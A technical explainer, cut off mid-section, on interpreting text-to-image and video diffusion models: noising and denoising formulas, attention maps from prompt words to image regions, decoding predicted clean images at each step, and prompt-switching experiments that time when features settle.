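# Interpreting how diffusion models generate images: denoising trajectories and maps from prompt words to pixels

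## How a diffusion model turns a prompt into a picture

A text-to-image diffusion model makes a picture from a written prompt. It starts with random noise, which a neural network removes over a number of steps, guided by the prompt, until a picture remains. Stable Diffusion, FLUX and Qwen-Image all come from this line of work. Because the picture forms gradually, anyone with access to the model's internals can stop at any step and record what is there, such as the half-finished picture or the strength of the link between a word and a patch of the image. Researchers who interpret diffusion models collect these traces and study how far they account for the finished picture.

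### Adding noise and taking it away

Training works in the opposite direction, by spoiling good pictures. The procedure takes a clean picture x₀, draws random noise ε of the same size from a normal distribution, and mixes the two:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here t is a time index, and ᾱ_t ("alpha bar") is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as t rises, on a schedule the designers fix in advance. The mixture is almost the clean picture when ᾱ_t is near 1 and almost pure noise when it is near 0. Suppose one number in the picture is 2, its noise value is −1 and ᾱ_t is 0.64. The mixture is then 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × (−1) = 1.0. Notation varies widely. *What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022), an early study of word maps in Stable Diffusion, uses α for the share of noise, so its 1 − α is the ᾱ_t above.

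The system's main network, the denoiser, takes x_t, the time t and the prompt, and estimates ε. Training reduces the squared error of this estimate over a very large number of captioned pictures (about 5 billion for Stable Diffusion 2.0).

To generate a picture, the system starts with pure noise and applies the denoiser repeatedly. In each denoising step, the denoiser predicts the noise in the current image, and an update removes part of that noise. Removing all of the predicted noise at once would give the predicted clean image, x̂₀. At the start, x̂₀ is only a blur, because many pictures are compatible with nearly pure noise and the best single estimate averages over them. Early steps have high noise and late steps have low noise, regardless of how a paper numbers them.

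The number of steps differs widely between models. Tang and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 2.0 for 30 steps. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), which announces a model released in October 2026, includes NVIDIA timings that use 50 steps for the base version and 16 for a distilled version, which was trained further to finish in fewer steps. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, trace features through FLUX.1 [schnell], an older distilled model, in four steps. With four steps, researchers can locate when a feature appears only to within a quarter of the run.

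FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 belong to a newer family, flow-matching models, which mix picture and noise along a straight line. Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, give the rule as

z_t = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε

with t running from 0 (clean) to 1 (noise). The same two numbers as before, 2 and −1, give 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−1) = 1.25 at t = 0.25. The denoiser in such a model usually predicts the direction of the line, ε − x₀, rather than ε itself; given the mixture and t, simple arithmetic turns one into the other. More troublesome for anyone comparing models is that the two time scales do not line up. At t = 0.25 the straight-line mixture holds signal and noise in the ratio 3 to 1, and the older formula reaches that ratio at ᾱ_t = 0.9, which may fall anywhere in a run depending on the schedule. So "the layout appears by step 10" means little across models unless the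 noise level at step 10 comes with it.

### The latent, the text encoder, the seed and guidance

Most of these models work on a compressed version of the picture, called the latent, rather than on pixels. A second network, a variational autoencoder (VAE), compresses each training picture into this much smaller array of numbers, which is the x₀ in the formulas. After the last denoising step, the VAE's decoder turns the latent into pixels. In FLUX.1 at a resolution of 512 × 512, Mazur and colleagues count 1,024 image positions, a 32 × 32 grid in which each position covers a square of 16 × 16 pixels. Any map taken from inside the model is this coarse until someone enlarges and smooths it, so a crisp edge in a published heat map may come more from the smoothing than from the model.

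Some models, such as Google's Imagen, don't use the latent design. Imagen denoises a picture of 64 × 64 pixels directly, then passes it to further networks that enlarge it. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) studied Imagen in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* and left the enlarging networks unchanged, reasoning that the small picture already determines most of the composition.

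A text encoder, a separately trained language network, splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a vector for each. The encoder also mixes meaning between tokens, so the vector for "fox" in "red fox" already contains some information about "red". Stable Diffusion uses an encoder from the CLIP family. FLUX.1 uses one called T5 for the token vectors, with room for 512 tokens in the set-up of Mazur and colleagues, and adds a single CLIP vector that summarises the whole prompt. This summary vector helps set the scale and shift of the activations in every layer of the denoiser, without reference to particular words or places in the image. A word can therefore affect a FLUX picture without appearing in a map of attention between words and image.

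The same division into parts persists in 2026. Unsloth's *Qwen-Image-2.1-GGUF*, a compressed version of Alibaba's current open model, contains only the denoiser, so users have to add a VAE and a text encoder, Qwen3-VL, to generate images.

The random seed is the number that determines the starting noise. Hertz and colleagues stress that two seeds with the same prompt produce drastically different pictures, so a comparison between two prompts has to use the same seed. But fixing the seed doesn't isolate the effect of a word. When Hertz and colleagues kept the seed and changed "lemon cake" to other kinds of cake, the structure of the new pictures hardly resembled the original, and adding "white" to "dog" often changed the dog's shape. Tang and colleagues also found in pilot experiments that minor changes to the input gave very different images, and they cite this as one of their reasons for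 reading attention weights instead of editing the prompt.

Most systems also amplify the prompt's effect by classifier-free guidance. At each step the denoiser runs twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and the system combines the two predictions:

ε̂ = ε_empty + w · (ε_prompt − ε_empty)

The factor w is the guidance scale. At w = 1 the formula returns the prompted prediction, but users of Stable Diffusion commonly set w around 7.5. If the two predictions for some entry of the latent are 0.20 (empty) and 0.30 (prompted), w = 7.5 gives 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95, far above both. Guidance complicates interpretation because the picture depends on the difference between two runs, while a word map normally comes from the prompted run alone. FLUX.1 [dev] avoids the second run by taking the guidance scale as an input to the network, so the scale changes the network's internal activations.

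### How words reach the image: attention

Token vectors influence the latent through attention, an operation in which one set of positions gathers information from another set, in proportion to how well they match. Its formula is

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Learned projections turn each image position into a query (a row of Q) and each token into a key and a value (rows of K and V). The dot product of a query and a key measures how well they match. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in each query or key, keeps the scores from growing with d. The softmax then converts the scores for each image position into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output for that position is the weighted average of the values.

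This example uses invented numbers. The prompt has three tokens, and a single image position has the query (1, 1, 1, 1), so d = 4 and √d = 2. Each value vector has only two entries to keep the sums short.

| Token | Key | Query · key | Score after dividing by 2 | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (6, 0) | (1.47, 0) |
| fox | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.67) |
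| snow | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (1, 1) | (0.09, 0.09) |

The position receives the sum of the last column, (1.56, 0.76). A word map that colours positions by attention weight would assign this one to "fox", which has two thirds of the total weight. But "red" contributes more to the output, 1.47 against 0.67, because its value vector is larger. A token's effect depends on its share in the mixture, which the weight gives, but also on what its value vector contains and what later layers do with the result. Much of the dispute over word maps is about this difference between a token's weight and its effect.

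Real models run many such operations, called heads, in parallel in every attention layer and at every denoising step. Generating one picture therefore produces hundreds or thousands of small maps, and researchers who publish a single heat map for a word must choose which of them to add up.

How the text influences the image depends on the denoiser's design. The older design, the U-Net, shrinks the image representation through a series of layers and then enlarges it again. In a U-Net such as Stable Diffusion 2.0's, text enters through cross-attention, where the queries come from the image and the keys and values come from the text. Every cross-attention layer uses the same text encoder output at every step, so a map for "fox" always refers to the same vector. Image positions exchange information with each other in separate self-attention layers. These layers can pass information that came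 from "fox" at one position on to neighbouring positions, and the cross-attention map does not show this.

Some of Imagen's layers add the text to the keys and values of self-attention, so that image positions attend to text and image together. The newer design, the diffusion transformer, uses joint attention, in which the text tokens also supply queries, so that image positions and text tokens all attend to one another. FLUX.1 has 19 double-stream blocks, in which text and image keep separate learned weights and interact only in the attention, followed by 38 single-stream blocks that process them as one sequence. Stable Diffusion 3.5-medium has 24 blocks, all double-stream, and 13 of them have an additional attention layer for the image alone.

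Attention maps are harder to interpret in FLUX.1 for two reasons. First, the softmax spreads each image position's weight over 1,536 candidates (1,024 image positions and 512 text tokens), so the weights on the prompt no longer add up to 1 and may all be small. Second, as Helbling and colleagues point out, each block updates the text vectors with information from the other tokens and from the image before passing them to the next block. By the middle of the network, the vector that began as "fox" may hold a good deal of information about the emerging picture, so attention to it is no longer simply attention to the word.

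### Where, when and why

People draw three kinds of claims from these traces. The first is about where a word shows up in the picture, for instance that the map for "fox" is bright where the fox appears. The second is about when a feature settles, for instance that the fox's position no longer changes after the eighth step. The third is about cause, that a particular token or internal feature made the picture come out as it did. Evidence for one kind of claim is often weak evidence for the others.

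Hertz and colleagues report evidence about place, timing and cause. For place, their averaged attention maps for a picture of a bear and a bird link the bear's pixels to the word "bear". For timing, maps from successive steps show that the structure of the image is already present early on. Neither observation establishes that attention produced the layout, because the maps could follow a layout that arose in some other way. To test cause, they generated a picture, changed a word of the prompt, and forced the first run's attention weights onto the second run. When they did this throughout a run whose new prompt asked for a car, the model produced a bicycle. Attention weights in Imagen therefore help determine shape, strongly enough here to override a noun. But the swap replaced the maps for all words together, so it does not show what any single word's map contributes.

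Adjectives show most clearly that a word can influence parts of an image it does not describe. When Tang and colleagues held the layout of a scene fixed and varied only an adjective, the entire image changed. If "blue" in "a blue teapot" also alters the table and the light, a map that covers only the teapot, as a viewer would expect, is wrong about the word's influence.

A map is plausible if it matches what a person expects to see, whereas a map or other trace is faithful if it matches what actually influenced the model's output. Tang and colleagues call their own maps plausible, which is accurate because they had human raters judge how well the highlighted areas reflected each word. Testing faithfulness requires changing something inside the model or in its input and checking whether the picture changes as the trace predicted.

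Researchers usually score how well a heat map locates an object by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two masks share divided by the area they cover together. One mask comes from outlining the object by hand, and the other keeps the parts of the heat map above a chosen threshold. If the hand-drawn mask covers 100 grid positions, the heat-map mask covers 120, and they share 80, the union is 100 + 120 − 80 = 140 and the IoU is 80/140, or about 0.57. A perfect match scores 1. Researchers average IoU over many objects to get mean IoU (mIoU), which they often multiply by 100. On the generated pictures of Tang and colleagues, a mask covering the whole image scored between 19 and 21 out of 100, so the baseline is well above 0.

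IoU measures plausibility because it uses a human outline as the standard of comparison. Helbling and colleagues compute it largely on existing photographs with known outlines. A high score on these photographs is good evidence that the model's internal representations can locate a dog, but it doesn't show why the model draws a dog in a certain place, since the model didn't generate the photographs.

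### Which generators can be inspected

Recording latents, attention weights or internal features requires the model's weights, the learned numbers that define the network. Several current generators have open weights, which anyone can download. FLUX 3 Image Klein, with 5.6 billion parameters, is among the newest, and Black Forest Labs also counts Qwen-Image-2.1 (7 billion) and Krea 2 (12.9 billion) as open. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, distributes a fast version of Qwen-Image-2.1 under a research licence. The older FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion models are still available, and most published interpretability work uses them.

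The closed generators include Midjourney V8.2, Google's Nano Banana, Adobe Firefly, Ideogram V4.5, FLUX.2 [pro] and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5. Customers can vary a prompt and compare the resulting pictures, but they cannot read attention weights or alter an internal feature. Staff at the company can, which is how Hertz and colleagues, most of them at Google, were able to study Imagen. Some of the best systems are closed. Fernandez (2026) reports in *Meilleurs générateurs d'images par IA* that GPT-Image-2.5 ranked first at the end of October 2026 among models that users can compare through a programming interface. Closed models do not always rate higher, though. In Black Forest Labs' evaluations, FLUX 3 Image Klein rated above both Ideogram V4.5 and FLUX.2 [pro].

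OpenAI's addendum to the GPT-4o system card (OpenAI, 2025) describes that model's image generation as autoregressive, unlike the company's earlier diffusion model, DALL·E. An autoregressive model builds its output piece by piece, conditioning each piece on the ones before. If GPT-Image-2.5 keeps that design, researchers with full access to its weights might still find no denoising trajectory like those of Stable Diffusion and FLUX.

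Researchers may not yet have studied the internals of a model whose weights are open. *DifFRACT*, from 2026, analyzes FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5-medium, both released in 2024. Its results need new tests before anyone applies them to FLUX 3 or Qwen-Image-2.1.

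## Displaying the picture at each denoising step

The unfinished picture is the easiest trace to record from an open model. At any denoising step, a researcher can pass either of two arrays of numbers through the decoder and look at the result. The first is the noisy latent x_t, which the sampler (the procedure that carries out the updates) passes from one step to the next. The second is the predicted clean image x̂₀, which the researcher calculates from x_t and the denoiser's output.

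Decoding x_t shows the actual state of the run, which looks like static much of the time. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Video Reasoning*, call such frames "noisy and uninformative" and decode x̂₀ instead. Gandikota and Bau (2025), in *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, compare intermediate images from a full model and faster, distilled ones. The decoded x̂₀ differ plainly between the models even though the decoded x_t look nearly alike.

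Published frames are not always clearly labelled. *VBVR-Pro* (2026) follows the method of Wang and colleagues but describes the decoded arrays as noisy latents. *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) refers only to decoded "intermediate denoising states". Anyone comparing frames from two papers may therefore be comparing static with a recognisable scene.

### Calculating the predicted clean image

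To get x̂₀, solve the noising formula for the clean picture and put the denoiser's estimate ε̂ in place of the true noise:

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε̂) / √ᾱ_t

In the earlier example, the clean value was 2, the noise was −1, ᾱ_t was 0.64 and the mixture was 1.0. If the denoiser predicts −0.9 instead of −1, x̂₀ is (1.0 + 0.54)/0.8 = 1.925, so an error of 0.1 in the predicted noise becomes an error of 0.075 in the picture. The noise error is multiplied by √(1 − ᾱ_t)/√ᾱ_t, which is 0.75 here but about 10 at ᾱ_t = 0.01. The same mistake therefore causes a much larger error in the earliest frames, where ᾱ_t is small.

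Flow-matching models need a different formula. If s is the noise level and v the denoiser's estimate of ε − x₀, subtracting s · v from the straight-line mixture x_s cancels the noise and leaves the clean picture:

x̂₀ = x_s − s · v

For the earlier mixture of 1.25 at s = 0.25, a perfect prediction of v is −3, so x̂₀ = 1.25 + 0.75 = 2. Some sampling code already calculates x̂₀. For instance, the sampler in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Super-Resolution under Gaussian Measurement Noise* (2025) returns it as pred_xstart.

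Gandikota and Bau reach the same picture by another route, which they call DT-Visualization, short for "diffusion target". They take the denoiser's current noise prediction, reuse it for every remaining step, and look at where the run would end. A deterministic sampler such as DDIM, which adds no fresh noise, moves to the next noise level ᾱ_u by mixing the two estimates again:

x_u = √ᾱ_u · x̂₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_u) · ε̂

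If we put this x_u into the formula for x̂₀ and keep the same ε̂, the noise terms cancel and we get the old x̂₀ back. In the example, a step to ᾱ_u = 0.9216 gives x_u = 0.96 × 1.925 + 0.28 × (−0.9) = 1.596, and the formula then gives x̂₀ = (1.596 + 0.252)/0.96 = 1.925 again. If ε̂ stays the same throughout, the run ends at this x̂₀ when ᾱ reaches 1, however many steps remain.

Gandikota and Bau's one-step rule lacks this property. Applied twice with a per-step α of 0.64, it subtracts 1.08 times the noise prediction before the final division, instead of the correct 0.77. Their final formula is still the standard one, so DT-Visualization is the same as displaying x̂₀.

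### Why early frames are blurred

An early x̂₀ is blurred because it averages over many possible pictures, and training on squared error makes that average the best estimate. *Zero-Shot Solving of Imaging Inverse Problems via Noise-Refined Likelihood Guided Diffusion Models* (2025) includes a short proof. Because the cross-term is zero on average, the expected squared error of any estimate is the spread of the possible pictures around their average plus the squared distance between that average and the estimate. No estimate can reduce the first part, and the second is zero only if the estimate equals the average. An ideal x̂₀ is therefore E[x₀ | x_t], the mean of all the pictures still possible, weighted by their probability.

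The smallest case that shows the effect has a "picture" of one number, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. After noising, the odds of +1 against −1 are exp(2√ᾱ · x/(1 − ᾱ)), from the ratio of two bell curves centred on +√ᾱ and −√ᾱ. Weighting +1 and −1 by these odds gives

x̂₀ = tanh(√ᾱ · x/(1 − ᾱ))

For an observed value of x = 0.5, the result depends heavily on the noise level.

| ᾱ | Probability of +1 | x̂₀ |
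|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 53% | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | 1.00 |

The value 0.05 never occurs in the data. It is a nearly even blend of +1 and −1, not a rough attempt at +1. An early frame is also a blend, so it is a mistake to treat it as an unfinished version of one picture the model has already chosen.

The predicted picture x̂₀ can be a blend even when the outcome is already fixed. With a deterministic sampler and an ideal denoiser, a positive x in this example always stays positive, so a run that starts at 0.5 is certain to end at +1. Yet its x̂₀ rises gradually, from 0.05 to 0.50 to 1.00 at the three noise levels in the table. Blur measures how little x_t alone narrows down the clean picture when noise is random, not whether this particular run could end elsewhere. A layout can also be readable inside the network before it is visible in x̂₀.

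*A Geometric Perspective on Diffusion Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) measured the paths of both arrays, averaging across 50,000 samples. The samples came from a model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, using a deterministic sampler and no prompts. The path of x_t was almost straight. It strayed at most 16 units from the line between its endpoints, which were 4,428 units apart, a ratio of 0.0036. The path of x̂₀ started near the mean of the training pictures and strayed 7 units from a line 26 units long, a ratio of 0.27.

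The straight path is weak evidence about how the picture forms, because nearly all of the distance that x_t covers is noise removal. Each CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, and the runs started with noise of standard deviation 80, so the starting noise has a typical length of 80 × √3,072, or about 4,434. The changes to the picture are tiny by comparison, which is why decoded x_t frames show so little about them.

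Chen and colleagues also used x̂₀ to stop denoising early. They tested this on pictures of bedrooms using FID, which measures the distance between the statistics of generated and real pictures, so lower is better. The noisy pictures after 54 denoiser evaluations scored 85.8. Taking x̂₀ at the next evaluation lowered the score to 11.4, and the results looked comparable to the finished pictures after 79 evaluations.

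### What the displays have shown

Gandikota and Bau used their displays to study why distilled models produce less varied pictures. They compared Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), an open model from 2023, with distilled versions of it. They generated pictures using prompts from COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, and measured how far each x̂₀ was from the final picture using DreamSim, a learned measure of visual difference. The distilled models had much of the final structure after one step, whereas the full model needed about 30% of its steps to get as close.

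Part of this contrast probably comes from the training objective. SDXL-Turbo, one of the distilled models, is trained with an added adversarial loss, which penalises pictures that a second network can distinguish from real ones. A model trained to produce a good picture in one to four steps cannot output a blurred average at the first step. Its sharp early x̂₀ is therefore no longer an estimate of the average, so the two models' frames show slightly different quantities.

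Stronger evidence comes from an intervention in which Gandikota and Bau let the full model perform the first of four steps and the distilled model the other three. The average DreamSim distance between pictures from different seeds rose from 0.264 to 0.350, slightly above the full model's 0.337. Skipping the distilled model's first step also increased variety. The distilled model's first step therefore restricts the range of pictures. But the gain was largest when the full model's step used almost no guidance, so weaker guidance may explain some of it.

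Gandikota and Bau also looked at one failure, in which SDXL was prompted for a dog and a cat on a sofa but produced only a dog. At the step labelled 10, x̂₀ had contained a cat's face, and they describe this as the model changing its mind. A more cautious reading is that pictures with a cat still had enough weight in the average at that noise level to leave a visible face. The frame is useful for debugging because it shows that the request for a cat had some effect before the cat disappeared. Finding out why the cat disappeared would take an intervention.

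Wang and colleagues decoded x̂₀ while video models, which denoise all frames of a clip together, solved visual puzzles. They mostly used a version of Wan2.2, an open video model, with extra training on puzzles. In a maze, several faint routes appeared at first, and one remained at the end. In noughts and crosses, several squares were marked at first. In another example, a rotating shape appeared in many orientations at once. They found such overlapping candidates in 72% of the 200 examples they inspected. They conclude that the model explores solutions in parallel and drops the bad ones, a process they call "Chain-of-Steps". *VBVR-Pro* describes the same patterns in SenseNova-U1, an image generator, which drew several candidate paths before only the shortest remained.

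An average over possible solutions would look much the same. If two routes through a maze are both still possible, their average shows both routes faintly, even if the model did no search. Wang and colleagues reply that ordinary blur lacks clear meaning, whereas these candidates are coherent and fit the task. They add that the puzzle-trained model shows more of them than general video models do. Neither point rules out averaging, because each picture in the average can be coherent, and a model that has learned the rules of a puzzle will average over legal moves.

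Replacing the whole latent with fresh noise at one step cut the benchmark score from 0.685 to below 0.3, while replacing one frame of the clip at every step lowered it much less. This is good evidence that the run depends on information carried from step to step. But fresh noise destroys everything in the latent, so the result does not show that the model was comparing candidates. In another experiment, averaging the internal activations of three runs with different seeds, in layers 20 to 29 at the first step, raised the score to 0.716. With six seeds, the score was 0.675. The activations at the first step clearly affect the answer, but this does not establish that the model is searching.

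The claim that these models correct their own mistakes has less support. In four open video models, including the puzzle-trained Wan2.2, He and colleagues decoded runs and labelled how the visible solution changed between steps 1, 2, 3, 4, 10, 20 and 40. Among 702 labelled pairs, the solution changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong five times. Wrong-to-right changes never exceeded 0.9% for any pair of steps. Changes from one wrong solution to another were far more common, at 24.8% between steps 10 and 20. These models solve few of the puzzles, which limits how many corrections could be observed, but the examples of self-correction in Wang and colleagues look like exceptions.

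Mazes also give the clearest evidence that the route appears early. In *Video Models Reason Early*, Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026) mapped where motion occurred in each x̂₀ and compared it with the finished clip's map. On small mazes, Wan2.2's maps at step 5 of 40 already had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the final ones. But an overlay of routes the model hasn't yet chosen between can also score high. For example, if two six-square routes share two squares, an even blend of both has a similarity of about 0.82 with either one.

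Two further results support the finding. When Newman and colleagues added fresh noise to an early x̂₀ and let the run continue, the new route differed from the old one by at most 25% on their measure, compared with 68% between routes from different seeds. They also used x̂₀ at step 5 to discard unpromising runs. This raised the success rate on small mazes from 86.8% to 98.7% with the same computing budget, so the early frames contain information about the outcome. For larger mazes, steps 10 or 15 worked better.

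Faint alternatives in the first few steps are compatible with this, since x̂₀ can still be a blend when the starting noise already largely determines the route. The evidence does not favour the idea that later steps continue to solve the problem. *The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models* (2026) tested predictions of colliding balls and found that additional denoising steps helped little as the chains of collisions grew longer.

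### How the displays mislead

Classifier-free guidance breaks the link between x̂₀ and the average. Because the formula for x̂₀ is linear in the noise prediction, guidance combines two clean images in the same way as it combines two noise predictions:

x̂₀(guided) = x̂₀(empty) + w · (x̂₀(prompted) − x̂₀(empty))

Suppose a prompt makes +1 three times as likely as −1 in the two-value example. At ᾱ = 0.01 and x = 0.5, the empty prediction is 0.05 and the prompted one is 0.54. With w = 7.5, the guided x̂₀ is about 3.7, which is too large to be an average of +1 and −1. Guided frames of real pictures may therefore have stronger contrast and more definite shapes than the prompted prediction supports. It is worth decoding both versions, because the guided one follows the sampler's path and the prompted one is closer to what the model estimates from the prompt. FLUX.1 [dev] does not produce the two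 predictions separately.

The decoder is another source of error because it was trained on the latents of real pictures, not on noise or blends. Its output is still readable with Stable Diffusion. According to *Noise-Free Score Distillation* (2023), this is because a fixed linear formula, applied to the latent at each position, already approximates the colour there. A latent of all zeros decodes to brown, so brown areas in an early frame may only mean that the latent there is near zero.

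Fine texture is less reliable. *Noise Crystallization and Liquid Noise* (2024) treats the Stable Diffusion decoder as an upscaler that can invent fine detail, and in its tests repeated encoding and decoding left vein-like marks. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025), which uses a different kind of autoencoder, even slight noise in the latents caused enough trouble that the decoder had to be trained with added noise. Rendering the same latent with the linear formula takes little compute and provides a check. If a detail appears only in the decoder's version, the decoder may have added it.

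*Uncovering Semantic Selectivity of Latent Groups in Higher Visual Cortex* (2025) points out that the formula for x̂₀ is the same for DDPM and DDIM. The two samplers still follow different paths, because DDPM adds fresh noise at each step. This noise may make an object vanish between two frames, and repeating the run with different noise from that step onward will show how often this happens. It also means that reusing one noise prediction to the end no longer describes what DDPM would do. Some samplers call the denoiser more than once per step, so a caption should specify the noise level and which call the frame came from.

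Models with very few steps produce few x̂₀ predictions to display. In a one-step model, the only x̂₀ is the finished picture. Wang and colleagues tried a four-step version of Wan2.2 and found that in some tasks the first step removed so much noise that the overlapping candidates were hard to see. The benchmark score fell from 0.685 to 0.605. However, they had combined the weights for speed and the weights for puzzle-solving at half strength each, so the shorter run may not be the only cause.

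### Tools

Diffusion Explainer, an interactive web page for learners, shows how Stable Diffusion forms a picture over its steps. Research toolkits focus more on changing the model's internals than on displaying its intermediate pictures. *DreamReader* (Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source toolkit for text-to-image models with four workflows, none of which is for displaying x̂₀ at each step. One alters or removes internal activations to find which layers and steps matter, and another steers the picture by pushing activations in a chosen direction. A third transfers activations between models or modules, and the fourth trains sparse autoencoders.

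Prakash and colleagues compare DreamReader with TransformerLens, which is for language models, and NNsight, a general library for reading and editing activations, including those of diffusion models. With DreamReader or NNsight, a user can compute x̂₀ by capturing the denoiser's output and applying the formula. The calculation must use the latent from before the update, because the updated latent belongs to the next noise level. Computing x̂₀ adds almost no time to a run, but decoding it takes longer. For the video models of Newman and colleagues, decoding one x̂₀ took about as long as 1.5 denoiser evaluations.

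## Finding out when each feature of the picture is settled

A decoded frame shows what the picture looks like at one step, but not what could still change. In the SDXL run, for example, the cat's face later vanished. To find out whether a feature is settled, researchers disturb the run at some step and check whether the feature survives. The answer depends on the disturbance, because a feature that survives fresh noise may still change under a new prompt. The claim "the dog's position is settled by step 20" is therefore incomplete without a description of the disturbance that failed to move the dog after that step.

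### Switching the prompt midway

*Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues, 2025) introduces Prompt-Conditioned Intervention (PCI), which changes the prompt during a run. PCI requires control over the sampling loop but no access to internal activations. The run starts with a base prompt that leaves some concept open ("a realistic photo of a person"). At a chosen step, the user switches to a concept prompt that adds it ("a realistic photo of an old person"), leaves the latent as it is and lets the run finish. A vision-language model, which takes a picture and a question as input, then judges whether the person in the finished picture is old.

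Repeating this with 100 seeds gives a success rate for that switch step, and repeating it for every step gives a curve. If the base prompt already produces the concept, the curve is meaningless, because the seed counts as a success however late the switch comes. For example, Stable Diffusion 2.1 often puts a mountain in "a realistic photo of a landscape". Sammani and colleagues therefore discard seeds whose base picture contains the concept. If too few seeds remain, they also steer the base run away from the concept with negative guidance. The seeds they keep are probably less favourable to the concept than average, so the curves may fall somewhat too early.

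Suppose 20 seeds give 18, 11 and 2 successes for switches at steps 10, 20 and 30 of a 50-step run. The rates are 0.90, 0.55 and 0.10. A straight line between the last two points reaches 0.50 at

20 + 10 × (0.55 − 0.50)/(0.55 − 0.10) ≈ 21

The standard error of the middle rate is √(0.55 × 0.45/20), or about 0.11. The crossing moves to about step 19 if the true rate is one standard error lower, and to about step 23 if it is one standard error higher, so 20 seeds are too few to distinguish two concepts whose crossings are two steps apart. With 100 seeds, the standard error falls to 0.05. Sammani and colleagues chose 100 after drawing repeated subsamples from 1,000 seeds and finding that larger samples added little stability.

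They report crossings on a scale τ that runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (clean), so a large τ is early. They call the crossing for a 50% success rate τ50 and the one for 70% τ70. In the example, τ50 is about 0.58 (step 21 of 50) and τ70 is about 0.69. The gap of 0.11 indicates how abruptly the chance of success falls.

Each crossing marks the last moment when switching to the new prompt still gives a given chance of producing the concept. The model may draw the concept later, since the new prompt stays in use until the end of the run.

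### What the deadlines look like

Sammani and colleagues ran PCI on five models. Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL are U-Nets, PixArt-alpha is a diffusion transformer that uses the older noising formula, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 [dev] are flow-matching models. The researchers used about 800 concept descriptions, covering people, objects, actions, materials, weather, style and more, and placed each concept in eight contexts.

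Style, time of day, weather, season and colour had the earliest deadlines in all five models. Gender and age came in the middle, and accessories such as glasses had the latest deadlines of the human attributes. In SDXL, a switch at τ = 0.41, after 59% of the time scale had passed, still added an accessory half the time. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the deadline was τ = 0.53 for accessories and τ = 0.69 for physical traits.

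The comparison between models is less certain. Sammani and colleagues conclude that flow-matching models fix concepts earlier than the others, but the same τ, like the same step number, can correspond to different noise levels in different models. At τ = 0.5, the ratio of noise to signal is 1.6 on the usual Stable Diffusion schedule. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 it is 1, or 3 if the sampler applies the model's usual shift towards high noise. Measured by noise level, the accessory deadlines of 0.46 in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 0.53 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 could therefore fall in either order.

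How late a new prompt can add something to the picture depends heavily on the scene. In SDXL, a baby could be added later at a playground than at a bus stop, and hospital scrubs could be added later in a hospital than in a street. A suit could be added later in a street than in a hospital. In a living room, a cat could be added later than a horse. We would expect these differences if the latent leaves a range of pictures open and the new prompt shifts the weight among them. Pictures with a cat on the carpet may still have some weight for the prompt to increase at a step where pictures with a horse have almost none.

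Other work on prompt switching is consistent with this. *Image Generation from Contextually-Contradictory Prompts* (2025) uses the prompt "a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday", which tends to produce a night scene with a moon from the earliest steps. Starting with "dog" and "bird" instead and switching to the real prompt later gives a wolf and a bat in daylight, because the time of day was settled before the species. *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) switches between two unrelated prompts to blend their subjects. Switching too early removes almost everything from the first prompt, and switching too late leaves out too much of the second.

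The PCI curves changed little when Sammani and colleagues reworded the prompts or used any of four vision-language models as judge, though they compared the judges on animals, which are easy to recognise. A late prompt switch can also fail because the denoiser relies less on the text by then, even if the picture could still change. Guidance multiplies the new prompt's influence, so a deadline applies to a particular model at a particular guidance scale.

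PCI can also run in reverse, switching from the concept prompt to the base prompt to see whether the concept disappears. Sammani and colleagues tried this on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL and found that removal stopped working considerably earlier than insertion. They did not use removal as a main measure because its curves were less stable and harder to interpret. A run that starts with "old" in the prompt moves towards an old person from the first step, and a switch between opposites such as night and morning behaves differently from one that only drops a concept.

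The asymmetry is still informative, because switching to the base prompt removes the instruction to draw an old person without adding one to draw a young person. If deletion fails, the latent already leads to an old person without further prompting. If insertion succeeds, prompting over the remaining steps can still override the latent. Both can be true at the same step, and the feature is then settled unless a new prompt specifies something different.

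The deadlines are useful for editing, where the aim is to add a concept without changing the rest of the picture. Switching to the new prompt earlier adds the concept more reliably but changes more of the picture. Across 1,760 edited pictures, switching at the 50% deadline beat two established editing methods on similarity to the original and agreement with the new prompt. Switching at the 70% deadline improved agreement further, but one of the two methods, which builds on the attention swaps of Hertz and colleagues, preserved the original better.

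### Reading features inside the network

PCI uses only finished pictures. A researcher with access to the denoiser's activations can test whether they already predict a feature at a given step, then edit them to see whether the picture changes to match.

The activation at one image position is a list of numbers, and a single entry rarely has a readable meaning. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network stores more concepts than it has entries by giving each concept a direction that involves many entries at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much smaller network that tries to recover these directions. It rewrites an activation a as a sum of a few features out of a long list:

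z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(a − b)))

â = W_dec z + b

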